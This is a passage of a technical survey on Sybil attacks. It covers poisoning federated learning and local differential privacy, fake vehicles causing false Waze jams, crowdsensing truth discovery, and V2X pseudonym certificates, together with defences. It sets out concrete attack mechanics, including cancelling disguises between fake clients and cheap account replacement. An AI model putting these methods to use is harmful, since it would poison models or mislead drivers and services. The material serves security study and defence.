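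Sybils can also do harm below the limit. If just two of them submit 6, the hospital at 5 has neighbours at 4, 6 and 6 and gets the lowest score, 3, so Krum picks the most extreme honest hospital instead of one near the middle. *Fall of Empires* proved that attackers who know the honest updates can even make Krum choose a slightly reversed copy of the honest average. They all submit this same copy, and the attack works when $N = 2f + 3$, just inside Krum's limit, and there are enough honest participants.

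The guarantee also requires that honest updates differ little from one another compared with the size of the step they agree on. The server has to choose $f$ in advance. *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes Krum and the trimmed mean as taking a known upper bound on the number of attackers as an input, but a service with open registration has no such bound. Fung and colleagues trained a model with ten honest clients that had similar data and five Sybils that tried to stop the training from finishing. Multi-Krum prevented this when $f$ was greater than the number of Sybils, but failed when $f$ was set too low, at 2.

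### Norm clipping

Norm clipping limits the size of each update. The server chooses a maximum length $C$ and shrinks any longer update to that length, keeping its direction:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

Here $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the length of the update. An attacker can no longer multiply an update by a huge number, as the fake clients in *MPAF* do. However, clipping limits each identity's update separately, so $s$ Sybils that send the same update of length $C$ together contribute $sC$.

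Honest updates usually point in different directions, so they partly cancel when added together. Suppose 1,000 honest clients each send an update of length 1, of which on average only 0.2 points towards a better model. If each update's length is capped at $C = 1$, then 200 Sybils pushing in exactly the opposite direction stop progress, and any more make the model worse. Those 200 Sybils are a sixth of all identities, far less than the half needed to control a median.

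Early experiments gave mixed results on how well clipping and noise stop backdoors. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on the attackers' share of clients. Clipping each update to a size limit weakened the known attacks considerably, and adding a little random noise helped further. The paper also noted that an attacker could design the most harmful update that fits within the limit, or spread the attack over several rounds. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) tested clipping combined with noise, and its backdoor still worked when the attacker held at least 50 of the 1,000 participants (5%) in a single round. Tighter clipping and stronger noise stopped the backdoor but made the model much less accurate at its main task. A Sybil attacker can increase its share of a round by creating more accounts.

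### Ten honest clients and up to nine Sybils

In 2020, Fung and colleagues tested several of these rules against Sybils. Ten honest clients trained a one-layer model to recognise handwritten digits, and each client held all the images of a different digit. The adversary added zero to nine Sybils, all holding the same images of 1s labelled as 7s. The team measured how many 1s in a separate test set the trained model classified as 7s. They compared a plain average, the median, trimmed means that removed 10% or 20% from each end, and Multi-Krum with $f$ set to the exact number of Sybils, the best case for the defence.

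Fung and colleagues found that two Sybils were enough to poison a model trained with ten honest clients under plain averaging. The model classified 96.2% of the 1s as 7s, with little effect on other digits. Only one honest client had any 1s, so the Sybils only had to outvote that client. Median and trimmed-mean aggregation also failed as the number of Sybils grew. All these aggregation rules failed in a second test too, where the Sybils planted a backdoor that made the model classify any digit with a white pixel in the corner as a 7.

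Multi-Krum did especially badly because of how it scores updates. With $s$ Sybils there are $10 + s$ clients, so each score covers the eight nearest neighbours. Each honest client has a different digit, so for simplicity we can assume that any two are about the same distance apart, and that each Sybil is that same distance from every honest client. An honest client's score is then eight times the squared distance. A Sybil has $s - 1$ neighbours at almost zero distance, so with five Sybils its score is only about four times the squared distance. Multi-Krum removes the five updates with the highest scores, and all five belong to honest clients. The same reasoning applies with just two Sybils, well inside Krum's nominal limit, because the condition that honest updates are similar still fails.

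A rule that removes outliers therefore protects the Sybils here. The client with the 1s looks unusual because no other client has any, and removing it removes the only correct evidence about 1s. The median has a similar weakness even without an attacker, because it discards strong pushes from a single client, and only one client pushes the model strongly towards recognising a 1.

The experiment is small and uses deliberately extreme data. Different hospitals, or different phones, usually have overlapping data, which would make honest updates more alike. But Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also conclude in their 2025 survey that differences between clients' data undermine robust aggregation, and *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reproduced the failure with medical data. With ten coordinated Sybils, median aggregation produced a model that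 gave every patient the same score, while Krum and the trimmed mean produced models that did worse than chance.

Sybils can also succeed without shared mislabelled data. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, 20 of 50 clients were malicious, and each created between five and nine Sybils. The malicious clients slightly altered images of 7s so that training on them would push the model towards classifying 1s as 7s, then gave these images to their Sybils. Adding Sybils made the attack more successful and reduced accuracy on other images only modestly. Adding malicious clients had a quicker effect, because each brought real data for designing the attack. These results are weak evidence about robust aggregation rules, because the server used a weighted average and, even with five Sybils per malicious client, the adversary controlled 120 of the 150 identities.

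### Noise added on the user's device

Some systems protect privacy by adding noise to each submission before it leaves the user's device. This method is called local differential privacy. Google has used it to collect Chrome users' home page settings, and Apple has used it to find popular emoji. A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection. Any given report may be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely for one true answer as for another, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and more privacy.

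In one such method, $k$-ary randomised response, the device chooses among $k$ categories. It reports the true one with probability $p$ and each of the others with probability $q$, where

$$p = \frac{e^\varepsilon}{k - 1 + e^\varepsilon}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{k - 1 + e^\varepsilon}.$$

With 100 home pages and $\varepsilon = 1$, a device names the user's real home page only 2.7% of the time, and each of the other 99 pages about 1% of the time. The server can't trust any single report, but it can correct the totals. If $c$ out of $N$ reports name a page, about $Nq$ of them would have done so even if nobody used it. The server subtracts these and scales up what remains:

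$$\text{estimated count} = \frac{c - Nq}{p - q}$$

An honest user of the page adds 1 to this estimate on average. A fake user can skip the noise and simply name the page, which raises both $c$ and $N$ by 1. The estimate then rises by

$$\frac{1-q}{p-q} = \frac{k - 2 + e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon - 1} = 1 + \frac{k-1}{e^\varepsilon - 1}.$$

For $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 1 + 99/1.718, or about 58.6. One fake report counts as much as 58.6 real users because the server corrects for noise that the fake user never added. If Sybils make up 1% of all accounts, they can raise a page's estimated share by about 59 percentage points. The effect grows with stronger privacy (smaller $\varepsilon$), so a fake report counts as much as about 6 real users at $\varepsilon = 3$ and about 154 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

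*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) studies attackers who create fake accounts to promote chosen items. It proves that stronger privacy makes three common protocols less secure against these attacks. In two of the protocols, the amount one fake report can shift an estimate does not grow with the number of categories. In one of these two, each device sends a yes or no for every category. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a fake "yes" adds only about 3.2 to that category's estimated count, but a fake user can say yes to several chosen items at once. In experiments on finding the most popular items, fake users making up 5% of the total pushed ten randomly chosen items into the top 15.

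Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, asked whether a better method could avoid the problem. If a fraction $m/n$ of users lie about their data but add the noise properly, they can skew the result by about $m/n$. Users who also tamper with the noise can skew estimated frequencies by roughly

$$\frac{m}{n} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon}$$

under any method in which each user sends a single message without further exchanges. The reason is general. Privacy requires a message to reveal very little about the user's data, so the server has to amplify small differences between messages, and it amplifies the attacker's along with everyone else's. With 100 categories and $\varepsilon = 1$, attackers could make the results worthless with something like a tenth of users. Cheu and colleagues found that the best methods come close to this limit but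 that popular ones are much easier to manipulate. They suggested checking that devices run the genuine software, or using cryptography to hide individual answers so that less noise is needed.

Servers can also check the estimates for signs of tampering, such as a share above 100%, which an adversary with 2% of accounts could produce in the home page example. Cao, Jia and Gong tested three countermeasures: rescaling the estimates to add up to 100%, searching for fake users by statistical patterns in their reports, and, when the attacker promotes only one item, identifying that item without finding the fake users. For the yes-or-no method with ten promoted items, the attack raised their combined estimated share by 158 percentage points. Rescaling cut this to 46, and finding the fake users cut it almost to zero. But against another method, the attack still gained 43 points when the server used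 both countermeasures. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) criticised the earlier detector for its many false positives and proposed a new one based on statistical anomalies. It also concluded that detection is not always possible when attackers adapt. An adversary who wants only a 10-point rise in the home page example needs about one account in 590 and so has little reason to send conspicuous reports.

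### What Sybils add besides weight

In the Krum example, the Sybil at 99 made its partner look central. A single account can't give itself this kind of support, however extreme its submission. The tactic works best with clones, because their shared data makes their updates nearly identical. That similarity can also expose them, and FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues, looks for it. Act-alikes are less similar, so they support one another less.

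Several identities can also divide an attack between them. If the server clips each update to length 1, an adversary who wants to contribute a push of length 50 can send it as 50 updates of length 1. The parts don't have to look alike. Fung and colleagues describe two Sybils that want to send updates $a_1$ and $a_2$ and agree on a disguise $\zeta$:

$$(a_1 + \zeta) + (a_2 - \zeta) = a_1 + a_2$$

Two fake identities can disguise their shared goal by adding opposite values to their updates, which makes the updates look different but cancels out when the server adds them. For example, if both want to push one parameter up by 2, they can send (2, 10) and (2, −10), where the second number belongs to a parameter that hardly matters. The identities must coordinate in every round. The method suits clowns, which make up their updates anyway. It depends on the server adding the updates together, because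 a median or Krum may keep one half of the disguise and discard the other.

An adversary with spare identities can replace any that the server removes. In 2020, Fung and colleagues noted that neither attacks nor defences yet made use of such turnover. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (2026) assumes a threat model in which the service suspends some suspicious accounts, but the attack continues because the number and identities of the fake users change from one collection period to the next. Replacement can be cheap. If the server removes each Sybil after ten rounds, an adversary who wants to keep 112 active needs about 11 new accounts per round. At the 3 to 50 cents that Cao, Jia and Gong quote for a phone-verified Google account, these would cost between 34 cents and $5.60 per round.

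Sybils that stay in the system can build up a reputation instead. Suppose a server gives more weight to clients whose past updates were useful. An attacker with one account loses that extra weight as soon as the account is caught. With 100 accounts, the attacker can behave well with all of them for fifty rounds, then poison the model with ten at a time while the other 90 keep their good records. But earning a reputation requires useful updates, which may be hard to produce without real data.

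## False reports in crowdsourced sensing

A navigation app estimates traffic from its users' phones. Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025), in *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, built a simple version of such an app to run inside a traffic simulator. Every second, each phone sends an account identifier, the road it is on, its speed and the time. The server averages all speeds reported for a road in the same second, averages those figures over the last five minutes, and updates the result every 30 seconds. Dividing the road's length by this speed gives the travel time, which a standard shortest-path algorithm uses to find the fastest route. Commercial services add historical data and more elaborate predictions.

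The server gets a phone's position and speed only from the app. Logins and encryption don't show that a car was on the road. A valid login shows only that a message came from a registered account, which often takes just an email address to create, and encryption shows only that nobody altered the message on the way.

More cryptography doesn't stop false reports. In the system that He, Ni and colleagues (2020) describe in *Private, Fair, and Verifiable Aggregate Statistics for Mobile Crowdsensing in Blockchain Era*, users sign their encrypted readings, and the customer buying the data can check that the server added them up correctly. If a phone on a quiet street submits 96 decibels, the signature is valid and the sum is correct, but the reading is false. He, Ni and colleagues treat Sybils as a way to collect extra rewards. Payment rules can make extra accounts unprofitable, but Lin, Yang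 and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Sybil-Resistant Truth Discovery Framework for Mobile Crowdsensing* that this won't stop someone who wants to falsify the result.

### False traffic jams on Waze

The best-known tests on a real service used Waze, a navigation app that had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) showed that a Sybil attack on a location service needs few resources. Wang, Wang and colleagues went much further in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2016), using software that appeared to Waze's server as cars.

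Such an experiment could send real drivers the wrong way, so the team had their university's ethics board review the plan, chose little-used rural roads, and ran the tests in the early hours of the morning. They scanned for real Waze users for miles around and stopped if one came near, which happened in two tests. They also tried to inform Google before first writing up the work.

One slow fake car was enough to make Waze show a jam on an empty road. The attack also worked on all 18 other roads that the team tried, in five US states and British Columbia. Waze marked a highway with a 65 mph limit as congested when the estimated traffic speed fell below 40 mph. The threshold was 20 mph on local roads and 15 mph on residential ones.

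Usually there are also real drivers reporting normal speeds. To see how Waze combined conflicting reports, the team sent groups of slow and fast fake cars past the same spot in different proportions. The speeds that Waze displayed didn't match a plain average, but they did match

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{maj}}\,N_{\text{maj}} + S_{\text{avg}}\,N_{\text{min}}}{N_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}}$$

where $N_{\text{maj}}$ and $N_{\text{min}}$ are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the larger group's speed, and $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the average speed of all the cars. In effect, the formula replaces each minority car's speed with the overall average.

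Suppose honest cars travel at 65 mph and fake ones report 10 mph. With three honest cars and two fakes, the average is 43 mph, and the formula gives (65 × 3 + 43 × 2)/5 = 56.2 mph. If a fake replaces one of the honest cars, the average falls to 32 mph, and the formula gives (10 × 3 + 32 × 2)/5 = 18.8 mph, which is about 37 mph lower and well below the 40 mph threshold.

At these speeds, a minority of fake cars can't create a jam. When just under half the cars are fake, the estimate falls only to about 51 mph, whereas a plain average would fall below 40 mph once 46% were fake. When just over half are fake, the estimate drops to about 24 mph. Waze's rule therefore behaved much like the median, holding up well against a minority of fakes but not against a majority. Wang and colleagues inferred the rule from outside Waze about a decade ago, and Waze may well use a different one now.

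In the largest test, the team ran 1,000 virtual vehicles from one server with a single internet address and had them crawl along a secluded Texas highway at 15 mph. A jam appeared on Waze after five minutes and stayed for the rest of the hour-long test. The vehicles used 11% of the server's memory and 2% of its processor. The test showed that Waze accepted 1,000 vehicles from the same address, but it is weak evidence that fake vehicles can outvote real drivers, because one would have been enough to start a jam on the empty road. A smaller 50-minute test provides better evidence of outvoting. Three slow fake cars kept a jam on the map while two fast ones, standing in for honest drivers, passed every ten minutes.

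Waze users can also report accidents, road closures and police. Other drivers who pass the spot can tap "thanks" or "not there", and two "not there" votes in a row delete the report. Sybils can therefore confirm one another's false reports. Google Maps displayed fake events from Waze without checking them, though it did not show the fake jams.

### What services do about it

In *Ghost Riders*, an expanded version of the study, Wang, Wang and colleagues considered checks that a service might add at registration. Attackers can pay to get past email checks, text-message checks and CAPTCHAs, and they can use software to give a false device number. They can also pass a check that a phone connects through a mobile network by paying for a mobile data plan.

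Waze responded to the research mainly by protecting privacy, because the team had also shown that fake cars could follow real users. It stopped showing where trips began and ended, removed data that identified users across trips, and required verification by text message before showing users identifying information about people nearby. The team got past the text-message check with a temporary number.

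In 2025, Söderhäll and colleagues knew of no commercial navigation service that had adopted measures to prevent or detect Sybils. Companies rarely publish their defences, so some may have measures that outsiders don't know about. Sboing, a traffic system whose methods are published, removes readings that lie far from the others. An attacker can defeat this by sending enough similar readings to form a separate cluster.

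Phones that report their positions accurately can also mislead a service. In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert walked slowly through the city with 99 phones, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam, as Malwarebytes' *Google Maps* (2020) recounts. The phones were real, but the service wrongly treated each one as a slow car.

### Few users overall, most of the users on one road

An attacker doesn't need a large share of a service's users, because the estimate for a road depends only on the reports from that road. Söderhäll and colleagues measured the effect on drivers by simulating a day of traffic in Ingolstadt, a German city. The simulation had 187,500 vehicles, half of them using the app. Ethical limits ruled out an experiment on real traffic.

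The first tests tried to divert one driver. If nobody else was reporting from the target road, one Sybil could do this by reporting a low enough speed, and extra Sybils made no difference. On three stretches that real users were also driving along, the attack needed at least 4, 6 and 12 Sybils. The number also depended on the next-best route, because the app diverts a driver only when the detour looks faster.

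The team then ran 54 attacks on larger groups of drivers, varying the roads, the time of day and the duration. The Sybils reported speeds of 0.5 metres per second, slower than walking pace. They made up about 3% of the app's users on average, but 76% of the users on the targeted roads. Travel time for diverted drivers rose by 20% on average.

That 20% covers only the part of each journey that changed, so the increase over a whole trip would usually be smaller. Drivers who took the targeted road anyway saw no clear effect, and some attacks during the morning rush even reduced the time that diverted drivers lost to traffic. Still, the simulation shows why 3% is a poor measure of safety here. It also shows that as real drivers avoid the road, fewer are left to contradict the false reports, so the attacker can keep the reported jam going with fewer Sybils.

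### Truth discovery

A service can improve on an average of reports if it knows which sources are accurate. Usually it doesn't, and has to estimate their accuracy from the same data. Truth discovery methods estimate the facts and each source's reliability together. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes their circular principle: sources that often provide true information get more weight, and information from sources with more weight is more likely to count as true.

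In the version that Lin and colleagues describe for sensing, $x_{ij}$ is the reading that account $i$ submits for task $j$, and $t_j$ is the current estimate of the truth. The server repeats two steps until the results settle:

$$w_i = W\Big(\sum_j D(x_{ij},\, t_j)\Big), \qquad t_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, x_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$D$ measures the distance between a reading and the estimate. $W$ is any decreasing function of the total distance, so accounts whose readings are close to the current estimates get more weight. The next estimates are averages of the readings, using those weights.

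Suppose three honest phones measure noise at three places, where the true level is always 60 decibels. Each phone reads 54 at one place, 60 at another and 66 at the third, and every place gets one honest reading of each value. Two Sybil accounts report 70 everywhere. Each account's weight is 1 divided by the sum of the squared differences between its reports and the estimated noise levels.

The starting estimate at each place is the plain average, 64. An honest phone's squared distances from the estimate add up to 10² + 4² + 2² = 120, and a Sybil's to 3 × 6² = 108. The honest phone's total is higher because its own errors add to it. Each Sybil therefore gets 11% more weight than an honest phone, which moves the estimate towards 70 and gives the Sybils still more weight in the next round.

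| Round | Weight of a Sybil relative to an honest phone | Estimate (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 64.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 65.8 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 68.2 |
| 8 | about 480 | 70.0 |

With a moderate lie, two Sybils out of five identities end up in complete control of the truth discovery estimate. The median would have given 66. Truth discovery handles a blatant lie well. If the Sybils report 80, they start out further from the estimate than the honest phones do and lose weight in every round. The estimate settles at about 60.9, much better than the plain average of 68.

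According to Li, Gao and colleagues, many of these methods treat sources as independent, which amounts to assuming that true answers will agree and false ones will differ. This assumption fails when Sybils all report the same false answer. Most methods also start by giving every source the same weight, so the outcome can depend on the majority.

Lin and colleagues show the effect with measurements of Wi-Fi signal strength, where numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal. Three honest users submitted readings from some or all of four places. An attacker used three accounts to report a strong signal of −50 at three of those places. The team combined the reports with CRH, a widely used algorithm from *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014). The attacker's reports changed CRH's estimates for the three places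 from −84.2, −75.2 and −72.7 to −56.1, −53.3 and −55.4. Sybil accounts outnumbered honest ones three to two at each of these places, so the median would have failed too.

The same weakness exists outside sensing. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) tested four truth-discovery methods on conflicting claims about who wrote which books. When ten Sybils gave the same wrong authors for each book, the share of correct answers fell to 23% for CRH, 10% for CATD, 6% for ACCU and 1% for TruthFinder. A database that ranked claims by the kind of evidence behind them, instead of counting supporters, stayed at 63%. This defense works only if an attacker can't also fake the kind of evidence, which is hard to rule out when every report comes from a phone app.

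### Grouping accounts that may share an owner

Some truth-discovery methods allow for sources that copy one another. Li, Gao and colleagues explain that shared mistakes are the main clue, because independent sources are unlikely to make many of the same errors. A server can then combine the copies' claims before comparing them with anyone else's. Lin and colleagues apply this idea to Sybils, but propose three ways to group accounts using signs of common ownership outside the readings.

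One detection method uses the phone's motion sensors, because tiny manufacturing differences give each accelerometer and gyroscope slightly different errors. Users hold the phone still for six seconds when they sign in, and the server extracts 20 features from each stream of sensor data, then clusters accounts with similar results. This can catch one phone with many accounts, but phones of the same model usually ended up in one cluster, so honest owners of a popular phone may look like one person. *Ghost Riders* cites later research in which the accuracy of such fingerprints fell quickly with large numbers of devices, such as 100,000.

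Another method compares which tasks the accounts completed. If two accounts share $T$ tasks, and $L$ tasks were done by only one of them, their affinity out of $m$ tasks in total is

$$A = (T - 2L)\,\frac{T+L}{m}.$$

In the Wi-Fi example, any two Sybils share the same three tasks, so their affinity is 3 × 3/4 = 2.25. An honest user who visited all four places has an affinity of 1 with each Sybil. Lin and colleagues' example groups this user with the Sybils, which is a false positive.

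Their trajectory method also takes timing into account. It compares the order and times in which accounts performed tasks, using dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences even if one runs faster than the other. An attacker who switches between accounts at each place leaves several nearly identical trails a minute or so apart. In the same example, this method grouped the three Sybils and no other accounts.

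The server then combines each group's readings into one value and gives larger groups less weight at the start. If $u$ accounts submitted data for a task, a group of $g$ of them starts with weight $1 - g/u$. At the first place in the Wi-Fi example, the two honest accounts start with 0.8 each and the group of three Sybils with 0.4. If the Sybil group's value is −50, the starting estimate is −72.8, compared with −61.4 for a plain average of all five accounts. Later rounds update the weights as usual, with each group counting as one source.

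Lin and colleagues tested this with ten volunteers, who measured Wi-Fi at ten places. Eight honest volunteers had one account each and two attackers had five each, so Sybil accounts outnumbered honest ones ten to eight. One attacker used a single phone and the other used two. All three grouping methods produced smaller errors than CRH in every setting, and grouping by trajectory worked best.

This result is encouraging, but the test was small and generously assumed that attackers could not tamper with their phones or fake the times of their reports. The virtual cars on Waze used no real phones. An attacker who invents every part of a report can also invent sensor data and a different route for each account, unless the service can check them independently.

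More recent designs use other traces. In *ARGUS*, Eryonucu proposes collecting a phone's battery level, temperature, charging and internet status over 24 hours at registration. Real phones should have different histories, so the server clusters accounts whose histories are too alike and uses a trained model to look for synthetic ones. Eryonucu considers attackers who add noise to one genuine trace or generate new ones, but gives no detection rates. *Trust assessment for mobile crowdsensing via device fingerprinting* (2023) sets a report's initial weight from its sensor fingerprint, then adjusts the weight by comparing reports.

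Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026), in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, clustered vehicles by the similarity of their GPS paths and achieved a 99% detection rate in sparse areas. They attribute some false positives in earlier methods to overlapping paths, since honest drivers in the same traffic jam also follow the same road. *RDPP-TD* (2025) considers workers who collude by submitting similar data. Device fingerprints won't link these workers if they are separate people with their own phones.

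### Physical meetings as links in a graph

Wang and colleagues proposed a proximity graph for Waze, based on evidence that an attacker couldn't simply type in. The graph links two accounts when their phones have been near each other. To check this, the server has one phone broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi, and a nearby phone sends back the code it receives. Two phones in moving cars completed this check 98% of the time within 80 metres. Links grow stronger with repeated meetings, and a few known Wi-Fi access points, such as those in hotels or cafés, serve as trusted starting points.

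The server then runs SybilRank, the trust-ranking method used at Tuenti, modified so that more trust flows along stronger links. Attack edges were easy to create on Renren but are hard to create here, because a meeting on the road doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Software on a server can't come within Wi-Fi range of a real car, so the attacker has to carry a physical phone near other users. All the Sybils' links to honest users run through such phones, which the team calls gateways.

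Wang and colleagues had no suitable record of real users' movements, so they simulated a graph of 10,000 honest users whose meetings followed a pattern found in other studies. They added 1,000 Sybils and started SybilRank from ten trusted points. They scored its ranking on the same scale as Alvisi and colleagues, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With a single gateway phone, the score stayed above 0.983 even at 50,000 attack edges. Smaller groups were somewhat harder to find, with scores of 0.90 for 20 Sybils and 0.95 for 50.

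An attacker did better by spreading the meetings across many phones. Lowering the score to 0.5 for 1,000 Sybils took at least 500 gateways, or one real phone for every two fake ones. For 3,000 Sybils, keeping the score below 0.75 took 60,000 attack edges across 500 gateways. *Ghost Riders* also replaced SybilRank with another graph method, SybilSCAR, which still scored above 0.9 against one gateway and above 0.8 against 100. The protection therefore seems to come mostly from the graph.

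Even if the ranking scores well, an operator still has to choose how many accounts to flag. The team flagged the lowest-ranked 10% to illustrate the error rates. That is 1,100 of the 11,000 accounts, so even a perfect ranking would flag 100 honest users along with all 1,000 Sybils. The simulated graph represents a mature service, in which 99.9% of accounts are connected. In a real service, new users and drivers in remote areas would have few links, and each city would need its own trusted points.

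The graph makes large numbers of Sybils expensive, which would have ruled out running a thousand fake cars from one cheap server. It gives less protection against small local attacks. The simulated attacks in Ingolstadt never had more than 151 Sybils on the road at once, and some had only 14. Someone who owns that many phones can drive them around, build up honest links, and report false speeds from all of them without any Sybils behind them. Weckert's 99 phones would also have passed the Wi-Fi check.

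### The cost of discarding reports

Wang and colleagues warn that ignoring reports that contradict one another would give an attacker another way to disrupt a service. If Waze dropped every set of inconsistent reports, two fake cars at 10 mph among three honest ones at 65 mph would remove the speed estimate instead of shifting it by a few miles per hour. The attacker would need only enough reports on each road to create a contradiction, not a majority, and could remove the estimates from much of the map. Waze's voting rule for events carried a similar risk, since the two "not there" votes that delete an invented accident could also delete a real one.

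Removing only the suspicious accounts is safer, but it loses honest reports whenever detection flags an honest account. For this reason, Lin and colleagues keep the data from suspected groups but give it less weight. *Ghost Riders* recommends giving less weight to new accounts with no links in the proximity graph and limiting how often they can look up nearby users. It suggests lifting these restrictions once the accounts have made some links, perhaps after one trip.

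Lower weights can help a great deal when honest drivers are present. In the earlier case, two honest cars and three fakes gave 18.8 mph. If each fake counted as a fifth of a car, the honest cars would hold most of the weight, and the formula inferred for Waze would give about 62 mph. But on a road with no honest drivers, a single fake car still determines the result, however low its weight, because the formula divides by the total weight. To limit this, a server could include the road's usual speed at that hour as an extra report, but the more weight it gave that speed, the longer it would take to show a real jam.

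## Invented vehicles in road-safety messages

Some cars broadcast their position and speed by radio so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a likely collision. A car has to sign each message with a certificate from a recognised authority, whereas a navigation app accepts reports from almost any account. One car can still pose as many, because every car has several valid certificates at once under privacy rules.

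*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a credential system for vehicle-to-everything (V2X) messages, designed for the US. Each car sends up to ten messages a second, containing the time and the car's position, speed and recent path. A receiving car checks the message's signature, then warns its driver if necessary. The design covered only warnings, so a false message could not make a car brake by itself. The biggest risk was that drivers would turn the system off after too many false warnings.

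Each certificate comes with a public key. The car signs its messages with the matching private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. According to the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), this tells the receiver that the sender is allowed to send this type of message and that only the certificate's holder could have produced it. A 2014 talk at CHES, a cryptography conference, pointed out that the signature also covers the time and location, so a receiver can spot an old message that someone has recorded and rebroadcast. But a car can sign a false position as easily as a true one, and a receiver can't tell whether two valid certificates belong to the same car.

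### Why one car holds many certificates

If a car used one certificate for years, anyone with enough roadside receivers could follow it around a city. Cars therefore use pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier, and switch between them, perhaps every five minutes. European rules require short-lived pseudonym certificates for routine messages, according to ISO/TC 204's *EU CCMS Security Policy*.

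The simplest design would give each certificate its own five-minute slot. A year has 105,120 such slots, and a car that rarely goes online may need three years' supply, or more than 300,000 certificates. Brecht and colleagues estimated that over 95% of them would go unused, because the average daily commute takes less than an hour. They chose instead to give each car at least 20 certificates for each week, all valid for that whole week, or at least 1,040 a year. They acknowledged that anyone who takes over such a car can pose as several cars.

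Later rules allow even more. *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a policy from 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies, requires at least 10 and allows up to 100 parallel pseudonym certificates for each type of permission. Each certificate is valid for a week plus an hour of overlap. One car could therefore appear as up to 100 cars, all with valid signatures.

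5GAA also requires cars to keep their private keys in a secure hardware module. This stops a thief from copying the keys to other devices, but an attacker who controls the car's computer may still get the module to sign false messages. If only one certificate were valid at a time, the module could prevent the car from signing as two cars at once, but that would again require hundreds of thousands of certificates.

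The authorities can revoke a car's certificates once they know it is misbehaving. In the US design, receivers can recognise all of the car's certificates from a revocation list that doesn't contain each one separately. But 5GAA requires a new list only once a month. Until a misbehaving car is detected and listed, other cars have to judge its messages by their content and by the radio signal that carries them.

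### Four standard attacks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-TraceGuard*, tested a detector on four attacks from VeReMi-Extension, a collection of simulated vehicle messages.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| False congestion in a grid | A block of invented cars around itself or a neighbour, each keeping its place in the formation | Unnaturally regular spacing and a high message rate |
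| Random flooding | Rapid messages with random positions and speeds, each under a new pseudonym | Positions that jump about, and very short-lived identities |
| Disruptive flooding | Copies of neighbours' real messages, sent faster under other identities | Bursts of messages, although the movement looks normal |
| Replayed traffic | Earlier movements of real cars under other identities, then random movement | A nearly normal message rate, but a copied track that suddenly turns erratic |

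Position and speed are of little use for detecting the last two attacks, because the attacker copies both from real cars. Xu and colleagues found that communication patterns, such as how often an identity sends messages and how long it has existed, were better for telling Sybils from honest cars.

Certificate rules would change two of these attacks in practice. Random flooding needs a new pseudonym for every message, so at ten messages a second, a car with 100 certificates would use them all in ten seconds and have to repeat them. A replay attacker can't rebroadcast a recorded message because its signed timestamp would be out of date. The attacker has to copy the recorded movement into a new message and sign it with one of their own certificates.

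### Effects on traffic lights and trajectory prediction

Traffic lights can also use these messages. Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq (2020), in *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems*, trained a controller for three junctions in a simulated street grid. In normal traffic, the controller learned by trial and error when to change the lights to keep delays short. The team then added nonexistent vehicles to the data the controller received.

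With ordinary lights that react to gaps in traffic, drivers waited 154.3 seconds per trip on average. The learned controller cut this by 52.4 seconds, to about 102. The Sybil attack then added 97.7 seconds, raising the average to about 200, which is worse than with the ordinary lights. Sybils also increased the delay at ordinary lights in a simulation of downtown Montréal, by about 23 seconds at one junction and 34 seconds across three.

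Al Mallah and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't need to identify any Sybils. The controller counts only a share $\beta_i$ of the vehicles in lane $i$, and gives a smaller share to lanes where an attacker could add more. Let $u_i$ be the lane's maximum traffic flow minus its current flow, which is roughly its room for fake cars. The defence treats the situation as a game against an attacker who picks the worst lane, so it chooses shares that add up to 1 and make the largest $u_i\beta_i$ as small as possible. The solution is

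$$\beta_i = \frac{1/u_i}{\sum_j 1/u_j}.$$

If two lanes have room for 10 and 30 more vehicles a minute, their shares are 75% and 25%. The defence recovered about 48.9% of the time lost to the attack, which would bring the average wait to about 152 seconds. Counting half the vehicles in every lane recovered 26.5%. Without an attack, the defence made waits about 25% longer than the undefended controller did, though still shorter than with ordinary lights. This is a serious drawback if attacks are rare, and the team suggests switching the defence on when the system detects signs of an attack.

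Drivers may also cheat for their own benefit. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, simulated a group of cars that each held several certificates and chose how many vehicles to claim to be when approaching a junction. The cars learned how many to claim without seeing the controller's rules, and considerably reduced their total travel time. The benefit shrank as more cars joined the group, perhaps because they competed for the same green lights.

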